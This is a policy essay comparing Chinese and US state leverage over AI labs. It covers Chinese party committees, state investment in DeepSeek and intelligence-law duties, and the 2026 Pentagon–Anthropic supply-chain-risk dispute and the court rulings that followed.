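**Party committees.** The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more full members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, its formal role is weaker. It is supposed to promote the Party's policies and see that the firm obeys the law, but it has no general power to overrule the owners. It still gives officials a channel into the firm, and a prudent executive will listen to it. Outsiders can rarely tell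 how much a particular committee matters. Since the rule applies to almost any sizeable company, having a committee is weak evidence that an AI lab takes instructions from the Party.

Special state shares, often called "golden shares", are small holdings that carry more power than their size would normally give. In 2021, an investor with links to the Cyberspace Administration bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar investor bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both companies also develop AI models, but the subsidiaries were in online media, where the state's main concern is what people see and read. The shares are therefore good evidence of state control over content, but much weaker evidence of control over AI research.

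**State investment funds.** The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the "Big Fund", the government's semiconductor fund. DeepSeek is its best-known investment. Until 2026, the lab's only funding came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the Big Fund was leading DeepSeek's first outside investment round. But when the round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor and contributed about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

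Most of the other investors had to accept unusually weak terms. They put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The national AI fund was the only exception and invested in DeepSeek directly, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* adds that the fund put in 1 billion yuan, has voting rights and can sell early. Both accounts rely on a single news report that cites unnamed sources.

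If the two accounts are right, the fund owns only about 0.25 per cent of DeepSeek, which was worth roughly 400 billion yuan after the round. That stake is too small to outvote Liang, and neither account mentions a veto or a board seat, so it is not a golden share like the one in ByteDance. But the fund's better terms suggest that Liang could not, or did not want to, treat the state like any other investor.

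DeepSeek raised more state money in a second round later in 2026. The round brought in nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that two state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, invested through a partnership that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's money, equivalent to roughly 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. The private companies Tencent and CATL each supplied more. DeepSeek has not disclosed the other terms, so it is unclear whether the new investors can vote.

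The state may want a stake too small to give it control because investing can help make Chinese firms' products fit together. The law professor Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, argues that the government invests for this purpose and manages Chinese technology much as a large company manages a digital platform. If DeepSeek adapts its models to Chinese chips, developers who use those models have a reason to buy Chinese chips too. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips. Zhang's explanation is plausible, but this example does not show that the investment gives the state influence. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before the fund's investment was complete, and a lab that cannot get enough American chips has its own reasons to use domestic ones.

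**Computing power.** The government can also help decide which labs get computing power. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising the largest state-owned enterprises has pushed them to build more computing capacity. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and dispatch computing power. This could give the government strong influence over Chinese labs because they are so short of chips. A lab that depends on a state-run data centre could lose a lot by quarrelling with officials, even if the state owns none of its shares.

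**Model registration.** Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it generally has to assess the service's security, including whether it produces forbidden political content, and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can so delay or prevent a public launch in China. Registration does not entitle the army to use the model or give officials a say in the company's research plans.

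The Chinese state is a very large customer. Ministries, local governments and state-owned companies can favour labs that follow official priorities, such as using domestic chips. This pressure affects even labs that never sell to the army, though a lab with enough private customers can more easily ignore it.

### Three cases

*China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC)* is a state-owned maker of military radars, drones and command systems. It won 90 of the contracts in the first CSET study, more than any other state-owned enterprise. One of its institutes won a $5.1 million contract to build a big-data information system. State ownership and a long history as an arms maker mostly explain these contracts, so calling them fusion adds little. The term is more useful for CETC's other activities, because the group has hundreds of commercial subsidiaries and its role in the fusion strategy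 is to bring civilian technology into military electronics.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone company, shows the policy working much as Beijing intends. A former designer of fighter aircraft at a state-owned company founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested heavily in it. Tengden does not report state ownership, so McFaul and colleagues count it as a nontraditional vendor. It won six AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. It also sold the army's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the Chinese army with a complete weapons system.

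Yet Tengden's founder came from the state arms industry and much of its early money came from governments, so the company is only loosely "private". The same problem arises with iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which the United States put under export restrictions in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the ultimate owners afterwards included iFlytek executives.

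*DeepSeek* is the hardest of the three to classify. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) writes that the Chinese army "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. A defence contractor also says it supplied the army with a DeepSeek-based tool for analysing public information. Haver warns that such contractors have an incentive to exaggerate, but the claim is easy to believe.

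Military use of DeepSeek's models does not show that the lab works for the army, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a contractor can download and adapt a model without asking. Haver also concludes that the army and China's defence industry have very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI. In one case, researchers from a Chinese military academy and two civilian universities built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model, but this does not show that Meta takes part in military-civil fusion. Showing that DeepSeek takes part would require evidence that the lab itself did something for the army, such as training a special model or sending engineers to help a military unit.

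DeepSeek's case also shows that the concept of fusion is ambiguous. It can mean that civilian technology serves the military or that a company itself takes part. DeepSeek's models fit the first meaning, but there is much less reason to say the company fits the second. Americans debating the issue often shift from the first meaning to the second.

### The allegation against Alibaba

The most serious public accusation against a leading Chinese AI developer concerns Alibaba. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo that contained declassified "top secret" intelligence. According to Asia Times's summary of the report, the memo alleged that Alibaba supported Chinese military operations against American targets and gave the army access to customers' data, including IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records. It also alleged that employees had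 passed on AI services and knowledge of "zero-day" software flaws, which the program's maker has not yet fixed.

Alibaba rejected the accusations as a malicious public relations effort to damage the recent improvement in trade relations. In June 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. The 188-entry list restricts these firms' access to American defence contracts and research funding but has no immediate legal effect on their ordinary business. Alibaba also denied the Pentagon's claim and said it operates independently of the military.

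The Cairo Review takes nearly the opposite view from the memo and says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the alleged help would come from Alibaba's cloud business and customer records. A company could hand over such data without its AI researchers working on a weapon. Only the allegation about AI services bears directly on the lab, and it is among the vaguest. It could describe both an ordinary cloud subscription and a model built for military hackers.

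The memo's reliability is hard to judge. Intelligence agencies may have sources that no outside researcher can match, and officials would not normally publish the details that would prove their case. But the memo comes from a government that is competing with China and restricting Chinese technology companies, and readers cannot check the evidence. The Pentagon's listing is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because it may rest on the same intelligence.

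The claim that there is "no evidence" is also limited, because a secret arrangement would leave little public trace. The CSET studies cannot settle the matter, because they exclude classified documents. The allegation is therefore a good reason to be careful about what one stores on Alibaba's servers, but it does not establish that Alibaba's AI lab is part of the military industry, and it provides almost no evidence about DeepSeek.

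### Would tighter control backfire?

The party-state has many ways to influence its AI labs but has not taken them over. The Cairo Review argues that doing so would destroy much of what makes them useful. Frontier labs depend on a small number of very good engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere and the freedom to change plans quickly. If a lab answered mainly to officials, some of its best people would leave and the rest would work more slowly, and privileged access to state computing power might not make up for the loss.

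China's leaders seem to accept at least part of this argument. In policy documents, they call for better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes, and a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of the system. According to Probasco and colleagues, state-owned arms makers have historically struggled to develop the technologies the army needs for "intelligentization", so the army increasingly looks to commercial firms. China would have much less need for military-civil fusion if state ownership were enough to produce good AI.

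One reply is that the party-state can get most of what it wants while the founders keep running their companies. Several state-backed investors bought into DeepSeek, for example, and Liang stayed in charge. The threat that engineers will leave is also weaker if the state can limit their travel, as China has begun to do with some AI researchers. But the Cairo Review considers gradual "over-steering" the main danger for China, because requirements that each seem harmless can together drive out the initiative that the state wanted to use.

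Another reply is that the fear of losing talent restrains Beijing only while the race is long and the labs cooperate. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might consider harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted official guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other priorities. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access to come before any formal seizure. In such an emergency, China's leaders might care more about controlling existing models than about keeping the people who could build the next ones, so the fear of losing talent is a poor reason to expect restraint.

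## What Chinese law requires companies to do for the security services

The Chinese security services do not need shares in a company, or a contract with it, to demand its help. Four laws oblige companies, including private ones, to assist intelligence agencies, hand over data, provide technical support and cooperate with counter-espionage investigations. (A fifth, the State Secrets Law, mainly concerns what people must keep hidden.)

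| Law | Who may ask | For what | Procedure | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence | "Necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | None specified for general requests | For "obstruction", a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime |
| Data Security Law (2021) | State security and police | Data needed for national security or criminal investigations | "Strict approval procedures", not described | Fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for the company and 10,000 to 100,000 for responsible managers |
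| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | State security and police | Technical support and assistance | None specified | An order to comply, then fines on the same scale |
| Counter-Espionage Law (2014, revised 2023) | State security | Answers, documents, data and access to equipment | Officers show identification; data and equipment also need approval from the head of a city-level or higher office | Data Security Law fines for withholding data; up to ten days' detention for deliberate obstruction |

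"State security" here means the Ministry of State Security and its local offices. A leading AI lab could easily pay the largest fine for withholding data, 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), but the threat to detain an executive is more serious.

### The four laws

The broadest duty comes from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), cited here in machine translation. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence agencies "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about the agencies' work. Article 14 lets the agencies demand this help. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organisations, and Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. But no article specifies who must approve an Article 14 request, whether it must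 be in writing, or what a company can do if it thinks the request is improper.

Officers can also retrieve files and enter restricted premises under Article 16. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up workplaces and equipment in those buildings. They must return the property and pay compensation for any loss. A company might receive such demands from agencies with different superiors, because military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

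The Data Security Law has a narrower purpose but covers almost anything on a computer. Article 3 defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). Read literally, that definition includes a model's weights as well as its users' conversations. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security obtain data "as necessary" for national security or a criminal investigation.

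Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The fine for a serious breach can reach 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing to give data to a Chinese security agency. A Chinese lab with American users could therefore face an American court order that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law.

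The technical-support duty in the Cybersecurity Law is now in Article 30, as CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Older commentary cites Article 28, which now covers security testing and the publication of software flaws. The duty itself is the same, since the amendment did not alter network operators' obligations, according to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. "Network operators" include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so a lab with an online chatbot qualifies. The law does not define "technical support", and it is unclear whether the term covers, for example, breaking a user's encryption.

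The Counter-Espionage Law has the most detailed procedure. *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the official English text from China Daily, requires an officer only to show identification before questioning a company about relevant matters. To inspect the company's electronic equipment or take its documents and data, the officer also needs approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above. At least two officers must take part, and they must record important searches and seizures on video. Article 26 limits them to what the assignment requires, and Article 11 bars them from using the information for anything except counter-espionage. Under Article 32, a company "may not refuse" when officers ask it for evidence of espionage.

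The broad definition of espionage weakens these safeguards. It covers the theft or illegal provision of state secrets and of any other document or data "related to national security or interests". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) complained that the law does not define those interests. A state security office can therefore describe many kinds of inquiry as counter-espionage, and the official who approves a demand works for the same service as the officers who make it. The NCSC also warned that Chinese security laws might compel American firms' Chinese employees to help with intelligence work.

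### The dispute over Article 7

Western governments and Chinese companies have argued about Article 7 since the law appeared, mostly because of the telecoms company Huawei. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) gave an influential broad reading. Earlier laws mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, but Tanner argued that this one moved their obligations from "defense" to "offense" by requiring them to help China gather intelligence. The most extreme form of this view, common in American politics, is that the law makes every Chinese company an arm of the intelligence services.

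By contrast, the law professor Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University wrote that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work "must be defensive in nature", as quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019). Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law cannot compel the company to gather intelligence against its customers' interests. Yang set out the opinion's main claims and put them to other lawyers in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (2019). Among American specialists in Chinese law, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position, while Donald Clarke found the opinion unconvincing and wrote more than ten pages explaining why, according to a blog post,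 *Huawei*.

The Chinese government has mostly sided with the narrow reading. In March 2019 the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, acknowledged that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but added that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Premier Li Keqiang said the same month that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not. The Foreign Ministry also said that Chinese institutions do not require back doors, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*. These policy statements do not give companies a right to refuse to assist intelligence work.

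The law's text partly supports the claim that intelligence work is defensive. According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, Article 11 directs the agencies to collect intelligence on acts by foreigners and their collaborators that harm China's security and interests. But Article 2 also gives the agencies the job of informing major national decisions, as any foreign intelligence service does, and ties their work to Xi's holistic concept of security, which is so broad that very little clearly falls outside it.

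Article 10 authorises intelligence work "at home and abroad", which makes it even harder to argue that the law applies only within China. Zhong Lun argued that the law does not reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and their employees. This may be right, but the law plainly covers the parent company in Shenzhen, which can often obtain information its subsidiaries hold. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that territorial reach was "a red herring", because a company that refused the state would face consequences whatever the law provided.

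The best argument for the narrow reading is the phrase "in accordance with the law". If it means another provision must authorise each kind of help, Article 7 compels very little by itself. Zhong Lun is right that no Chinese statute expressly lets officials demand a back door. But Article 14 separately lets the agencies require "necessary" support when they act lawfully, and the law defines neither "necessary" nor "intelligence work". Lester Ross, a partner at an American law firm in Beijing, called the back-door argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the broader question of how Huawei must cooperate.

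The drafting history doesn't help companies much either. According to Tanner, legislators removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, but kept "organisations", which would normally include a company.

The broad reading therefore better matches the text on what the agencies may ask for, but the claim that every company is an arm of intelligence is overstated. Article 7 requires companies to help with intelligence work, but not to collect intelligence on their own initiative. By contrast, Article 16 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it. The agencies' power to demand help is also not evidence of how often they use it. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), a political-risk briefing, describes the law as partly a catch-up measure that consolidated existing practices. If so, companies probably received similar requests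 before 2017, and repealing Article 7 would change less than its critics suppose.

### Remedies and their limits

Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law lets any organisation report agencies that exceed or abuse their powers, requires the authorities to investigate promptly and forbids retaliation. But Tanner notes that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is pending.

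The Counter-Espionage Law goes a little further by letting a company that objects to a penalty or a coercive measure, such as a seizure, ask for an official review within 60 days and then sue. Because this right covers penalties and coercive measures, a lab that wanted to contest an ordinary request for data might first have to refuse it, be fined and then challenge the fine.

Companies' general route to court is the Administrative Litigation Law, which lets them sue government agencies over fines, seizures and unlawful demands. The law excludes "acts of state" in fields such as national defence and foreign affairs, but the Supreme People's Court has interpreted that term fairly narrowly. It covers acts that bodies such as the State Council or the Central Military Commission carry out in the name of the state, and the declaration of a state of emergency. An ordinary demand for a company's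 data should not count as an act of state.

Other exclusions are probably more important. Companies cannot sue over actions that state security takes under the express authority of the Criminal Procedure Law, so the ministry can remove a dispute from the administrative courts by opening a criminal case. Companies also cannot challenge decisions that a statute makes final, including security review decisions under Article 24 of the Data Security Law. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the demand, so the agency might have the data long before a judge considers the case.

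Even if a court accepted a suit against the Ministry of State Security, the judges would not be independent of the ministry, because the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission oversees both the courts and the security services. In 2022 the Party chose Chen Wenqing, who had just been minister of state security, to head the commission. Chinese plaintiffs do win cases against local governments over matters such as land and licences, but a suit against the ministry would be far harder to win, because Article 2 of the Counter-Espionage Law places counter-espionage work directly under the Party's Central Committee.

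No company is known to have contested a demand from the security services in a Chinese court. When Yang asked lawyers what would happen if Huawei refused, a partner at a Chinese firm answered that "China does not have such a litigation path". Yang found no public example of a company refusing Beijing, except by leaving the country. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of a precedent is normal. The secrecy duties would also hide a successful refusal, so a company could have negotiated a demand down without the public knowing.

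Companies' compliance has occasionally become public. Yahoo, for example, gave Chinese authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005.

The closest case to open defiance is the ride-hailing company Didi's, which listed its shares in New York in 2021 despite regulators' warnings about data security. The authorities opened a cybersecurity review, inspected its offices at length and removed its apps from Chinese app stores for 18 months, according to RANE's *Beijing Passes a Counterespionage Law in the Face of Multiplying Threats* (2023). Didi also left the New York exchange and was fined $1.2 billion. It had ignored a regulator's warning, not an intelligence request, and the fine was for breaking data laws. But the fine was roughly 16,000 times the maximum for withholding data from state security, so an executive who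 looked only at the penalty for refusal would badly underestimate the risk.

### An example: user logs and a job for an officer

Suppose officers of the Ministry of State Security visit a private AI lab that runs a public chatbot. They ask the lab to hand over its user logs and give one of their colleagues a job.

The law clearly permits the first request in some form. If the officers are investigating espionage, they can use Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law, with approval from the head of a city-level office. Otherwise they can cite national security under Article 35 of the Data Security Law. The lab will have something to give them, because Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep certain network logs for at least six months. (Those logs record how the network runs and any security incidents, and need not include conversations.)

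The officers may not take more than their assignment requires, pass on the lab's trade secrets or use counter-espionage material for another purpose. These limits would matter if the officers asked for every user's conversations to investigate one suspect. But the law does not give the lab a right to see the reasons for the request, and no outside judge has to approve it. The law also does not require anyone to tell the users, and the duty to keep intelligence secrets may prevent the lab from telling them. Foreign users are not exempt if their data is on a server in mainland China.

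The legal basis for the second request is much less clear. No article in the four laws expressly obliges a company to employ an intelligence officer, and none forbids it. Article 12 of the National Intelligence Law lets the agencies establish "cooperative relations" with organisations and individuals, which suggests that both sides must agree. But the agencies could argue that a job is "necessary" assistance under Article 14. Article 15 also permits, after strict approval, "identity protection measures", which probably include false identities for officers. The 2017 risk briefing assumed that Chinese firms would have to give intelligence officers cover. This is a reasonable prediction of what the ministry would expect, but the laws do not expressly require it.

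The law also doesn't specify how long the officer could stay, who would pay the salary or whether the officer could see the model's weights. The ministry might not need the agreement of the lab's management. Article 7 applies to individual citizens as well as organisations, so officers could recruit an employee and require that person to keep the relationship secret. None of the four laws requires the officers to inform the employer. In the United States, by contrast, specific rules restrict intelligence officers who want to join a private organisation secretly.

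Whether the officers could demand the weights themselves would depend on why they wanted them. Weights are data, so the ministry could probably demand a copy as evidence when investigating their theft. It would have a weaker case if it wanted the model for its own hackers, because the Counter-Espionage Law limits how officers can use what they obtain. It would then have to argue that the model was "necessary" support for intelligence work under Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, or that supplying it was technical support under the Cybersecurity Law. This matters much less for a lab that publishes its weights, since the ministry can download them.

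## How the United States buys AI from companies that can refuse

The leading US AI labs are private companies, and the government is mainly their customer. Officials who want to use a lab's model usually have to buy it under a contract that sets out what the government may do with it. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the lab can decline the business and the government can go to a competitor. In 2026 the Pentagon punished a lab that declined, and the courts have been considering ever since whether it was allowed to.

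### Contract, dependence and ownership

A contract gives the government only what the lab has promised, and only while the contract lasts. A side that can't easily replace the other depends on it, which gives the other side leverage beyond the contract's terms. Owning shares in a company gives the state votes and, with enough shares, the power to replace the managers. The Pentagon can buy from a lab without depending on it, and it can depend heavily on a company even if it owns no shares in it.

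After 1945 the United States increasingly bought its weapons from private companies such as Lockheed and Boeing instead of making them in its own arsenals and shipyards. The government was the only important customer for many of these firms, and it paid for the research, wrote the specifications and inspected the work. In the early 1960s the military and the space programme also bought most of the first integrated circuits, so even the young chip industry depended on government orders. By contrast, investors and commercial customers paid for most of the development of frontier models, and the Pentagon came to the labs as one buyer among many.

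In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with machine learning, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Some officials criticised the company, but the government did not punish it. The Pentagon found other suppliers, chiefly the data-analysis company Palantir, and in September 2026 Defense One reported that Maven was becoming "the Pentagon's everything app".

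Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that December its Gemini model became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies later that year. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. By then the leading labs had mostly stopped arguing about whether to work for the military, and the remaining question was which uses they could exclude.

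### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an eager supplier at first. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic let these customers do things that it forbids others to do, including some offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to follow these terms, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a particular use.

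In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all of its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

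An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

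Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening either to exclude Anthropic as a danger to national security or to compel its help as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

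On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were removing Claude.

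Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. After wider criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

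The published wording on weapons suggests why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. It bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so the clause restrains it much less than Anthropic's would have.

The formal justification for the punishment came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk Anthropic posed on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

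### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
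| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation and the wider ban | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In April the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two early rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their Pentagon work.

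The government's lawyers did not defend Hegseth's boycott as he had announced it, in a post that seemed to require contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, they told the San Francisco court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and that the Section 3252 designation did not stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for the military.

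In August Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Michael's own memo, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Anthropic also showed, and the government did not dispute, that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

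Anthropic's victory changed little at the Pentagon. A week later, Michael said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 law was indeed still in force.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and he accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions". On his reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product by controlling what it will do, so the law covers a company that openly builds its own restrictions into a model. He answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch" by saying that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that the company shapes each one in training.

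Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, means something deceptive, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that is honest about its terms. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) takes Henderson's side and warns of uncertainty for every technology firm that sells to the military. (CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

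The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

Lin's explanation is much more convincing for the government-wide ban and the boycott, since neither was needed to replace Claude at the Pentagon and both came with attacks on Anthropic's ideology. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the exclusion from military systems, but the government's lawyers weakened it by arguing in San Francisco that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, Anthropic would not have removed it by accepting "all lawful uses".

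On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's order blocks the other designation, as well as the boycott and the government-wide ban.

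### Should a supplier be able to rule out lawful uses?

The Pentagon said that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD, so the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits on military use. The Pentagon argues that this is the role of Congress, the courts and elected leaders, and that a company unaccountable to voters should not add its own limits. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government in the appeal, makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot plan around an important system if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If they did, it is easy to see why a military customer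 would object.

I would put most weight on a simple reply, which is that this argument justifies buying from someone else.

Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", and a supplier has a veto only when the military depends on its model alone. The Pentagon can avoid that dependence by using a second supplier, which it said in June that it would seek. The government does not need to label the company a security threat or frighten off its other customers to prevent a veto. Henderson added that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

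Anthropic bases its case partly on what it knows from testing Claude. It thinks a mistake in an autonomous weapon could be grave, much as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine for a use it was not built for. It also argues that "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, because the law was written before anyone could analyse so much information about so many people at once.

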